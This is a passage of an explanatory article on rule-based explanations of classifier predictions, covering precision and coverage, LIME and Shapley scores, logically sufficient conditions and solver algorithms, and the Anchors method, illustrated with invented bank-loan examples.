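# Rule-based explanations of classifier predictions

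## What a rule-based explanation is

A rule-based explanation is a short if-then statement that accounts for one output of a classifier. A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a bank's program takes the details of a loan application, such as income, age and number of missed payments, and returns "grant" or "refuse". These details are the case's features. An explanation of one refusal might be "if the applicant has missed two or more payments and earns under 20,000 a year, then the program refuses".

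Part of the demand for explanations comes from law. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) read the European Union's data protection regulation as prescribing "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" when a machine decides about a person. Their paper also supplies most of the vocabulary. The instance is the case whose prediction needs explaining. A black box is a classifier that outsiders can query but not understand, either because its owner keeps its inner workings secret or because they are visible but unintelligible to humans, as with a large neural network. A rule has the form "if premise, then outcome", where the premise is a conjunction, a list of conditions on features that must all hold.

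Rules can also take other forms. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes m-of-n rules, which apply when any m of n conditions hold, and ordered lists, in which the first matching rule determines the outcome. Rule-extraction methods mostly use plain conjunctions.

The assumption that an investigator can freely query the black box is reasonable in a court case or when a manufacturer stress-tests its own product. But in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) describe harder situations, where the investigator has only a fixed sample of past decisions or doesn't know all the features the classifier uses.

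### Precision and coverage

Suppose 100 people apply to the bank. Twenty of them have missed at least two payments and earn under 20,000, so they satisfy the premise of the rule above. The classifier refuses 19 of the 20. The rule's coverage is 20/100, or 20%, and its precision is 19/20, or 95%.

Suppose also that the classifier refuses 40 people in all. The other 21 refusals do not count against the rule because they fall outside its premise, and they need explanations of their own. Precision measures how well the rule matches the classifier's decisions, not whether those decisions correctly predicted who would repay.

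Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the formal version. Write f for the classifier, x for the instance, D for a distribution of cases, and A for the premise, with A(z) = 1 when case z satisfies it. Then

precision(A) = E over z drawn from D(z | A) of 1[f(z) = f(x)]

coverage(A) = E over z drawn from D of A(z)

Precision is the probability that a case satisfying the premise gets the same label as the instance, and coverage is the probability that a case satisfies the premise. Data miners had earlier called these quantities a rule's confidence, P(B | A), and its coverage, P(A). Both depend on D, so the same rule can have different precision and coverage on the bank's real applicants than on artificial ones made by altering x.

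Precision and coverage are each of little use alone. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Nothing Else Matters* that it is trivial to get perfect precision by adding conditions until only the instance itself satisfies them. In the example, that gives a precision of 100% and a coverage of 1%. A premise with no conditions covers everybody but has a precision of 40%, because the classifier refuses 40 applicants in 100.

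### One prediction or the whole model

A rule that explains one refusal is meant to describe only a small part of the classifier's behavior. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues distinguishes outcome explanation, which gives the reasons for a single output, from model explanation, which requires a readable model that imitates the black box on all cases. Researchers usually call these local and global explanation.

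Explaining individual predictions is much easier than reproducing all of a classifier's decisions, according to Turner's *A Model Explanation System* (2016). In one example, Turner trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on a German credit dataset with 48 possible features. For 99% of the test applicants, his method produced an explanation that used either credit history or checking account status. But when he restricted the model to those two features, it disagreed with the original on 22.4% of the test cases.

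A developer can also avoid the black box and train a readable model from the start. The usual choice is a small decision tree, a flowchart of tests on features in which every path from the top to a final label is an if-then rule. Such a model is its own explanation, which avoids the risk that an explanation built afterwards for a black box is wrong about how it works.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that using only readable models is too limiting. The vocabulary a model needs to judge whether a sentence is favourable or hostile is so large that no short set of rules will be accurate. A black box can work on numerical codes for words while its explanation uses the words themselves. A developer can also replace one black box with another and keep the same style of explanation, so users don't have to learn a new one. They concede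 that a readable model is preferable where law or ethics demands exact explanations, or where a few carefully built features make it as accurate as the black box. Those exceptions may well apply to a loan table with a dozen columns, but they will seldom apply to photographs and free text.

### Feature scores, the main alternative

Most explanations of single predictions are lists of feature scores rather than rules. Each score is a number for one feature's contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which has four steps.

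1. Perturb the instance. For a text, LIME removes random selections of words; for an image, it greys out random patches.
2. Query the classifier on every altered version z and record the output f(z), usually the probability of the label in question.
3. Weight each version by its closeness to the instance, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is here a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
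4. Fit a linear model g that makes the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² small while using at most K features, and report its weights. Here z′ is a string of ones and zeros that records which parts of the instance the altered version keeps.

In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as contributing to the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about the patient. Using 5,000 altered versions of the input, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

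Scores of this kind can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's scores for one post showed that the prediction depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

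Lundberg and Lee (2017) define a form of Shapley-value scores in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation starts from the classifier's average output and reveals the instance's features one at a time, recording how much each shifts the expected output. A feature's score is its average shift over every possible order of revealing the features. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the average output and the output for this instance.

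### The same refusal as a rule and as scores

In an invented example, the bank's classifier refuses an applicant, giving a 0.95 probability of refusal against an average of 0.40 over all applicants. The table compares the rule above with invented Shapley-value scores.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Condition in the rule | Score towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | at least 2 | +0.31 |
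| Yearly income | 18,000 | under 20,000 | +0.22 |
| Loan requested | 12,000 | none | +0.08 |
| Years in current job | 5 | none | −0.06 |

The scores sum to 0.55, the difference between 0.40 and 0.95. The applicant learns from them that her missed payments weighed more than her income, and that her five years in one job counted slightly in her favour. The rule does not include this information, but it tells her that anyone with two missed payments and an income of 19,000 will almost certainly also be refused, whatever loan they request. She cannot conclude this from the scores, because they describe her application and the list does not show how much another application can differ before they stop being valid.

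Ribeiro and colleagues make this criticism of linear explanations in general, using the example of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME assigns "not" a positive weight. A reader who assumes the same weight applies in a sentence containing "not good" will predict the opposite of what the classifier does. The rule "if the words 'not' and 'bad' both occur, then positive" prevents this mistake because its premise specifies when the rule applies.

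Rules do not replace scores, because a rule gives no number per feature. Someone who wants to know how much income mattered needs a local linear model, such as the one LIME fits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, includes Anchors only as a boundary case for this reason. It describes LIME, which produces a local linear model, and Anchors, which produces a local rule, as two ends of one design space.

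### From neural networks to single predictions

Rule extraction predates LIME and the current interest in explanation. By the mid-1990s there were enough techniques for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to publish a *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, which warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* derived if-then rules from trained networks. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree to approximate it. They reported that the trees were readable and had high fidelity, meaning they agreed closely with the network's outputs.

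TREPAN's tree describes the whole network. Turner's Model Explanation System (MES), presented in a 2015 workshop paper and extended in 2016, moved to rules for single predictions. His motivating case was credit card fraud, where a classifier raises alerts, many of them false, and a human analyst must decide what to do about each one, which is hard without a reason for the alert. MES attaches to each alert a simple condition, chosen for its statistical link to the classifier's output. Turner called MES the first method to explain black boxes without loss of accuracy by taking on the easier task of explaining one case at a time. That claim is too broad if it includes feature scores, since *Anchors* cites methods from 2010 that already explained individual predictions of any classifier.

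Two methods from 2018 gave the approach its present form. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had sketched in *Nothing Else Matters* in 2016, searches for a rule under which the prediction stays the same with high probability when the other features vary. LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), by Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, trains a small decision tree on artificial cases near the instance and extracts from it a rule for the prediction and rules for the opposite outcome. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists rules as one of the main types of explanation for tabular data, along with feature scores.

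### Where a rule holds, how surely, and for whom

*Nothing Else Matters* judged explanations by coverage, precision and effort. For any rule, these correspond to which cases it applies to, how reliably it holds for those cases, and who can use it.

The premise of a single rule nearly settles which cases the rule applies to, but when a user collects several rules, they can conflict: the premises of two rules overlap but their outcomes differ. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) looked for such conflicts in boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks on several datasets, generating anchors for every case in the validation data for each model. It found conflicts in every combination of model and dataset. The models that predicted best tended to have the smallest share of them.

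Rules differ in certainty. A rule may hold for every possible case that satisfies its premise, or only for most of the cases sampled. The bank's rule is the weaker kind, since one applicant in the example had missed two payments and earned under 20,000 but still got the loan. A refused applicant who heard of this could fairly ask what other factors affected the decision.

Usability depends on the reader as well as on the rule. Guidotti and colleagues cite the reader's available time and expertise, since people facing an imminent disaster need something simple, while an expert may prefer a larger and more detailed model. Readers also differ widely in how many rules they can handle. Ribeiro and colleagues repeat two cases from an earlier paper by Alex Freitas, one in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a patient user analysed 29,050. In the works they reviewed for their 2018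 survey, Guidotti and colleagues found no real experiment on how long people take to understand an explanation. Some researchers instead counted conditions or measured the depth of a tree.

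## Rules that guarantee a prediction

The bank's rule about missed payments and low income had one exception among the 20 applicants it covered. Some methods look for rules that have no exceptions for any possible applicant. The premise of such a rule is a sufficient condition for the prediction, which means that whenever it holds, the classifier gives the same output, whatever the other features are. No sample of cases can establish this, so these methods start from a complete description of the classifier and use logic to rule out counterexamples.

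### Sufficient and minimal conditions

Write f for the classifier, x for the instance and S for a subset of the features. S is sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z such that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S

To turn S into a rule, use the instance's values on the features in S as the premise and f(x) as the outcome. The rule has 100% precision under any distribution of cases, but its coverage depends on the distribution. Coverage can be tiny for numerical features, since very few people earn exactly 18,000. The definition works best when features take few values, or when a feature like income is first divided into bands.

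The full set of features is trivially sufficient, so researchers want S to be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A minimal set is not always the smallest sufficient set, as the example below shows.

Minimal sufficient conditions have three names in the literature. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call them prime implicant explanations. An implicant of a logical formula is a conjunction of conditions that makes the formula true whenever it holds, and it is prime if no condition can be removed without losing that guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, call them abductive explanations, after abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On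 The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prefer "sufficient reason". They point out that some prime implicants of a classifier's formula are false of a given instance and so cannot be reasons for the classifier's output on that instance.

Exact rules for the same classifier never conflict. If an input satisfied the premises of two rules with different outcomes, the classifier would have to give it both outputs. Anchors can conflict only because they allow exceptions.

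### A loan with two sufficient conditions

Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no debt, or if she has a guarantor. There are eight possible inputs.

| High income | No debt | Guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve |
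| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The applicant in the first row has all three advantages. The set {guarantor} is sufficient for her approval, since all four inputs with a guarantor get "approve". It is also minimal, because the empty set covers all eight inputs and three of them get "refuse". The set {high income, no debt} is sufficient too. It is twice the size of the first set but also minimal, because neither feature is enough alone. The classifier refuses the applicant in the sixth row, who has a high income, and the one in the seventh row, who has no debt.

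She might also want to know what could have cost her the loan. Losing any single advantage would not, as rows two to four show. Losing the guarantor and the high income would, and so would losing the guarantor and acquiring a debt. The minimal sets of features whose change can flip the output are therefore {guarantor, high income} and {guarantor, no debt}. Researchers call these contrastive explanations. Each of them shares a feature with each sufficient condition:

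| | {guarantor, high income} | {guarantor, no debt} |
|---|---|---|
| {guarantor} | guarantor | guarantor |
| {high income, no debt} | high income | no debt |

For every classifier and every instance, a set of features is sufficient exactly when it intersects every flipping set. If a set S shares no feature with some flipping set T, changing the features in T can change the output while leaving S untouched, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some counterexample agrees with the instance on S, and the features on which it differs contain a flipping set that S misses. Building on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the full result in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They showed that the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that intersect every minimal flipping set, and that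 the minimal flipping sets are the minimal sets that intersect every minimal sufficient set.

One consequence is that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient condition if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set, as the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. Someone who gives all the answers therefore cannot hide a feature's influence by answering "why?" instead of "why not?". *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) uses the example of a classifier that accepts loan applicants who are employed and are also either male or property owners. Alice is employed but is neither male nor a property owner, so the classifier rejects her. The only minimal sufficient condition for her rejection is {not male, not an owner}. This condition includes gender, and changing her gender alone would get her the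 loan.

Giving a single answer is riskier. Having a guarantor is enough to get the first applicant approved, but she would have got the loan without one. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason, so by their standard the bank cannot tell her that it approved the loan because of her guarantor. They also call a characteristic necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. Changing a necessary characteristic alone always changes the decision. This applicant has none, since her two sufficient reasons share no characteristics.

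### Finding a condition by deletion

A table is enough to find the answer when there are eight inputs, but 30 yes/no features produce over a billion. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) therefore use a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a list of constraints or proves that none exists. Their basic algorithm goes through the features once.

1. Start with S containing every feature.
2. Take one feature out of S.
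3. Use the solver to search for a counterexample, an input that agrees with the instance on the remaining features but gets a different output.
4. If the solver finds one, put the feature back. If it proves that there is none, leave the feature out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features, then return S.

For the first applicant, if the algorithm tries removing income first, income stays out of S because no input with no debt and a guarantor gets "refuse". Debt also stays out, because no input with a guarantor gets "refuse". Removing the guarantor too leaves S empty, and the solver can return any of the three refused inputs, so the algorithm puts the guarantor back and the result is {guarantor}. If the algorithm instead starts with the guarantor, that feature stays out, but the solver finds counterexamples to the other two removals, so the result is {high income, no debt}.

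One pass through the features is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If removing a feature makes the set insufficient, removing that feature from any subset of it would too, so there is no need to try again later.

The order of removal can determine whether the result is useful to a reader. One experiment in the 2018 paper explains a network that distinguishes handwritten ones from threes. Removing pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right produced a condition consisting of the lower part of the picture. The condition was logically correct but, by the paper's own account, gave no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels far from the centre produced a different condition, and starting with the dark pixels produced another.

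The solver needs the classifier written as constraints. In the networks of the 2018 paper, each unit computes a weighted sum t of its inputs and outputs max(0, t). The encoding writes t = y − s, where y and s are at least zero, and adds a yes/no variable that forces one of the two to be zero, so y must equal max(0, t). Doing this for every unit turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem with good commercial solvers.

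Finding the smallest sufficient condition takes a different algorithm, which relies on the intersection property. It keeps a list, initially empty, of sets that every sufficient condition must intersect. In each round, it computes the smallest set of features that intersects every set on the list and uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, and the algorithm adds to the list the set of features on which the counterexample differs from the instance. Computing the smallest intersecting set is a hard problem, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice and that this method is often faster than a direct search.

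### Which classifiers are small enough

Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) ran both algorithms on a laptop for networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. They allowed 30 minutes to explain all the cases in a dataset. The table gives averages per case for five of their twelve datasets, with the faster of the two types of solver they tried.

| Dataset | Features | Size of minimal condition | Seconds | Size of smallest condition | Seconds |
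|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting records | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| Backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | not finished | not finished |

On most of these datasets, the smallest conditions use about one feature fewer than minimal conditions, which hardly seems worth the extra time. For images of 784 pixels and networks with 15 or 20 hidden units, finding a minimal condition took about 53 seconds on average, and the search for a smallest one never finished within an hour.

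Finding the smallest condition is harder than running the deletion algorithm. The deletion algorithm makes only one solver call per feature, though each call can be slow because it solves an NP-hard problem (one with no known algorithm that is fast in every case). A search for the smallest condition must determine whether there is a small set of feature values such that every input agreeing with it gets the same output. Nesting "every" inside "there is" puts this problem in a harder class, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the number of solver calls can grow exponentially with the number of features.

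The structure of some classifiers makes these computations easier. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) observes that checking whether a set is sufficient for a decision tree takes time proportional to the tree's size, so deletion is fast and needs no solver. Finding the smallest sufficient set is still much harder. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all of a tree's minimal flipping sets can be listed in polynomial time, which is not true of its sufficient conditions. *ReasonX* (2026) calls sufficient reasons "generally intractable" and says they are practical only for sub-classes of decision trees. That seems too pessimistic if the user wants only one minimal reason. Its better objection is that the definition requires a value for every feature, so it does not apply to a loan application with the income left blank.

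Shih and colleagues handle naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. They first compile the classifier into a decision diagram, which is a flowchart whose branches can rejoin. The diagram gives the same output as the classifier on every input. For n yes/no features, its size grows at worst in proportion to 2^(n/2). With 30 features, that means tens of thousands of nodes, compared with about a billion rows in a table of every possible input. The growth is still exponential, so this approach also becomes impractical with enough features.

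Guaranteed explanations still cannot be computed for large neural networks. Recent work replaces the solver with programs that verify properties of networks, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that these programs do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Its own method is for neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each read only one or a few features. It reports much smaller explanations than plain deletion gives, but it also proves that finding the smallest one stays at the second level of the hierarchy for these models, even when each small network reads only a few features. Other work narrows the guarantee. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), a condition counts as sufficient if the output stays the same under every change of at most a fixed size ε to the remaining features. Such a condition gives no assurance about an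 applicant whose other details are quite different.

None of these methods works on a black box, because they all need access to the classifier's inner workings. Liu and Lorini (2022) point out in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* that the whole logical approach assumes a white box, meaning a classifier whose function is fully known. A bank could use this approach to explain its own decisions, and so could an auditor if the bank handed over the model, but a rejected applicant could not.

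### Impossible inputs and long rules

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, object that a strict guarantee often requires an explanation to include many features, which makes it harder to understand. The 2018 results support this objection. Minimal conditions used an average of 60.5% of the features across the twelve datasets, and in some cases the algorithm could not remove any. For the digit images, they averaged 64% of the pixels.

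One suspected cause is that the solver searches all combinations of feature values, including ones that never occur. A single counterexample of this kind is enough to keep a feature in the rule.

The natural fix is to give the solver constraints on the inputs as well. Liu and Lorini (2021) include this in their definition by letting the set of inputs leave out some combinations of feature values. Their example is a constraint that excludes anyone who is both male and pregnant. The deletion algorithm works as before, except that a counterexample now has to satisfy the constraints. This can never make a rule longer, because constraints only remove counterexamples. A set of features that was sufficient stays sufficient, and some of its features may become unnecessary.

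In the guarantor example, suppose the bank takes its debt data from a register that lists only people on low incomes. No input can then combine a high income with a debt, so {high income} becomes sufficient alone. This halves the length of the rule, but the applicant can no longer see from it that the classifier still checks for debt. If the register starts to include high earners, the classifier will refuse those who have a debt and no guarantor, even though the rule guarantees approval. The guarantee holds only if the constraint does, so regularities that someone noticed in last year's applications are a much weaker basis for it than facts of logic, such as each question on a form having one answer.

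Constraints also remove only part of an explanation's length. {High income, no debt} needs both of its features even if all eight inputs are ordinary. Ignatiev and colleagues noticed something similar in their digit images, where the shape of a one often fits inside the shape of a three. The explanation of a one has to include pixels outside the stroke, because the digit might be a three if those pixels were bright. No one can write down a constraint that separates pictures of digits from arbitrary arrangements of pixels. An input that is very unlikely but not impossible satisfies every constraint, so it still counts as a counterexample.

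### Sufficient with high probability

Another way to shorten rules is to tolerate some counterexamples as long as they are rare. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define a set S as δ-relevant if

P( f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

where y is a random input and every combination of values is equally likely. Setting δ = 1 gives back the strict definition. In the guarantor example, three of the four inputs with a high income get "approve", so {high income} is δ-relevant for any δ up to 0.75. The empty set qualifies up to 0.625, because five of the eight inputs get "approve".

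The relaxation shortens rules but makes the search harder, because checking a candidate set now requires counting counterexamples rather than just looking for one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for δ from one half up to, but not including, 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is complete for the class NP^PP, which combines a search over sets with a counting problem for each set. In practice, an algorithm can estimate the probability by sampling. The theory accommodates this by allowing either answer when the probability is just below δ, but the search over sets remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so no such algorithm can guarantee much better than that.

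These are worst-case results, and particular classifiers can be much easier. But the deletion algorithm also no longer guarantees a minimal set, because fixing another feature can now lower the probability. For example, the classifier approves an applicant with a low income, a debt and a guarantor. The probability of "approve" is 0.625 with no features fixed, but it falls to 0.5 when her low income is fixed. An algorithm that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop at a set from which two features could have been removed together. For decision trees, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a fast algorithm that can also stop too early but usually returned minimal sets in their experiments. They also report that finding the smallest δ-relevant sets for trees is efficient in practice.

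Most possible inputs never occur, so it is odd to treat them all as equally likely. Amoukou and Brunel instead use the distribution of the data and estimate the probability with a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on random samples of the cases. They need the classifier's outputs but not its inner workings. To estimate the probability for a set S, they send the instance down each tree. At a split on a feature in S, the instance takes its usual branch, and at any other split it takes both. The procedure gives weight to the training cases that end up in the same place as the instance. The estimate is the weighted share of those cases that have the instance's label. Amoukou and Brunel prove that, under assumptions about the forest and the data, the estimate converges to the true probability as the sample grows.

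They then look for the smallest S whose estimated probability is at least 0.9. To keep the search manageable, they consider only the ten features the forest uses most often, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets to check.

The last step turns S into a rule with ranges. The trees divide the space of inputs into boxes. The algorithm starts from the box that contains the instance and merges it with neighbouring boxes as long as the estimate stays above the threshold everywhere inside. The largest such box is called a sufficient rule. For example, the rule might be "income between 15,000 and 20,000", whereas under the strict definition it could only be "income = 18,000".

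In a test with artificial data, only five of 100 features affected a numerical output. The sign of the fifth feature determined whether the output was the sum of the first two or of the next two. Amoukou and Brunel's method found 99% of the features that mattered for each case, and 2% of those it selected were irrelevant. Shapley-value scores found 73% and LIME found 50%. The comparison somewhat favors the rule-based method, because Amoukou and Brunel chose this formula knowing that earlier work had shown both kinds of score to do badly on it. The ranges in the rules did provide information that a list of features would not. For one case, the rule included the condition that the fifth feature be above zero, which is the threshold at which the formula switches between the two sums.

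On three real datasets, about criminal reoffending, health and staff turnover, the rules gave the right output for 95 to 97% of the unseen cases they covered and averaged between one and two features each. They were far shorter than the strict conditions of 2018, although the datasets and classifiers were different. The rules also changed little when an instance had slight noise added, as 50 noisy copies produced an average of 1.1 to 1.5 different rules.

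The user gets an estimate, which can be wrong where the forest's training data contains few similar cases, but the threshold applies at every point in the box. Anchors estimates the probability by querying the classifier on altered copies of the instance. It applies its threshold only to the average over everything the premise covers, so a rule can pass even if it always fails for one small group of applicants.

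## Anchors: rules that hold with high probability

The rules Anchors produces can have exceptions, but the method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can explain classifiers far too large for a solver, including ones for photographs and free text.

### What counts as an anchor

Ribeiro and colleagues call a rule an anchor if the instance being explained satisfies its premise and the rule's precision is at least τ, which they set at 0.95. They measure precision on randomly altered versions of the instance, drawn from a perturbation distribution D.

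Calculating this precision exactly would take a query for every version that D can produce. An algorithm can only estimate it from a sample, and samples can mislead. The working definition therefore adds a second probability:

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ limits how often a covered case may get a different label, and δ limits the chance that a rule that falls short of τ is accepted because of an unlucky sample. If several rules qualify, the best is the one with the largest coverage under D, since it describes the classifier's behavior on more cases.

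In the film-review example from the first section, the classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is {"not", "bad"}. At least 95% of the altered sentences that keep both words also get a positive label. The anchor gives no prediction for sentences that lack either word.

The definition applies to any classifier that takes queries. For a program that tags words as nouns or verbs, one anchor is "if the previous word is a determiner, then 'play' is a noun". For a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again, one anchor for re-arrest is that the person is male, black and unmarried, has one to five prior offences, and committed a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that it would be unfair to use this model for bail decisions, because race and gender feature prominently in its anchors.

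### Building the rule

Even 30 features allow over a billion rules, so Anchors builds a rule up from nothing instead of trying them all.

This example uses the bank from the first section, which refused 40 of its 100 applicants, and the applicant with two missed payments and an income of 18,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, D is the 100 applicants themselves and τ is 0.9. The figures for the single conditions are invented.

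| Premise | Applicants covered | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| income under 20,000 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| at least 2 missed payments | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| both conditions | 20 | 19 | 95% |

In its simplest form, the search starts with the empty rule and tries adding each condition that the applicant satisfies. It keeps the condition with the highest precision, here the one about missed payments. It then adds a second condition in the same way, reaches 95% precision and stops.

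The algorithm has to estimate the figures in the last column by querying the classifier, and it should not waste queries on hopeless candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is a machine whose payout rate is the rule's precision. To play it, the algorithm draws an altered case that satisfies the rule, queries the classifier, and records a 1 if the label matches the instance's and a 0 if it does not.

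An existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, decides which machines to play.

1. Calculate a lower and an upper confidence bound for the precision of each candidate.
2. Find the candidate A with the highest average so far and, among the others, the candidate A′ with the highest upper bound.
3. If the upper bound of A′ exceeds the lower bound of A by no more than a tolerance ε, return A.
4. Otherwise, draw one more case for each of the two, update their bounds and go back to step 2.

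Suppose the bounds are 0.68 and 0.89 for missed payments, and 0.47 and 0.74 for income. The upper bound for income is 0.06 above the lower bound for missed payments, so with ε = 0.1 the algorithm stops and picks missed payments, even though the two ranges overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it picks is within ε of the most precise candidate. A candidate with a low upper bound gets few queries because it never becomes A or A′.

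The tolerance ε affects only which candidates survive a round. The final rule's lower bound must still exceed τ. If τ lies between a promising rule's two bounds, the algorithm keeps sampling until one of the bounds crosses τ. This can take very many queries if the rule's true precision is almost exactly τ. Two candidates can also be hard to separate, in which case Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a larger ε or δ, or a cap on the number of samples.

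### Keeping several candidates

Keeping only one rule per round is risky, as the film review shows. "Not" and "bad" each probably make a positive label less likely on their own. A search that keeps only the best single word would therefore start with some other word and might never try the two together.

The full algorithm uses beam search, which keeps the best B rules in each round and extends all of them. The review has five words, so with B = 10 the search keeps all five one-word rules in the first round, and {"not", "bad"} is a candidate in the second.

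Beam search also lets the algorithm aim for coverage. After finding an anchor, it continues searching, keeping the anchor with the largest coverage so far and discarding every candidate that does not cover more. Adding conditions can never increase coverage, so a discarded rule could not have grown into an anchor with larger coverage. In the bank example, once the search has found the rule that covers 20 applicants, it discards every rule that covers 20 or fewer. The search ends when no candidates are left.

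Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. They left studying the effect of these settings to future work.

### Where the altered cases come from

For tabular data, the algorithm creates altered cases by keeping the features in the rule fixed and copying all the other values from a single case in a dataset. The copied values fit together because they belong to one real person, but they may not fit the fixed values. For example, an altered loan application could combine an income of 18,000 with the loan amount requested by someone who earns ten times as much.

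Numerical features must first be divided into bands, because otherwise a rule could only specify a single value, such as one exact income. The software library Alibi, whose version of the method builds on code released with Ribeiro and colleagues' work, uses bands that each hold an equal share of the training data, such as a quarter or a tenth.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching the instance exactly is always an anchor, so the search is certain to find something. That guarantee can fail with these bands, because two applicants can fall into the same band on every feature and still get different outputs. Alibi's documentation warns that sometimes no rule can reach τ, and that the program then returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that failed, so users need to check the precision reported with each rule. On the other hand, if a bank approves 97% of all applications,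 the empty rule already passes, and the explanation of an approval contains no conditions.

For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, choosing words of similar meaning more often. The altered sentences are coherent and as long as the original. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the released code instead defaults to replacing each word outside the rule with the token "UNK" with probability one half, so the classifier has to label strings like "UNK movie UNK not bad". Alibi offers both methods, and a third in which a language model fills the gaps.

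For images, the algorithm divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, keeps the patches in the rule, and covers the rest with part of another picture. In one example, a large image network labels a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consists of several patches of the dog. The network still gave "beagle" over 90% probability when those patches appeared on pictures of underwater scenes, the sky or a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues call this distribution of composite images "quite unrealistic". They think it gave some insight into the network but cannot be used to compare explanations of different images.

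The 95% applies only to cases drawn from D, a limit that someone who reads only the rule cannot know about. The sentence "The ending was bad and I do not recommend it" contains both "not" and "bad", so it satisfies the anchor's premise, but the review is clearly negative. In every altered version of "This movie is not bad", the two words stay side by side at the end of a five-word sentence. The algorithm never tested sentences in which they are far apart, so the anchor's precision gives no assurance about such sentences.

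### A test with simulated users

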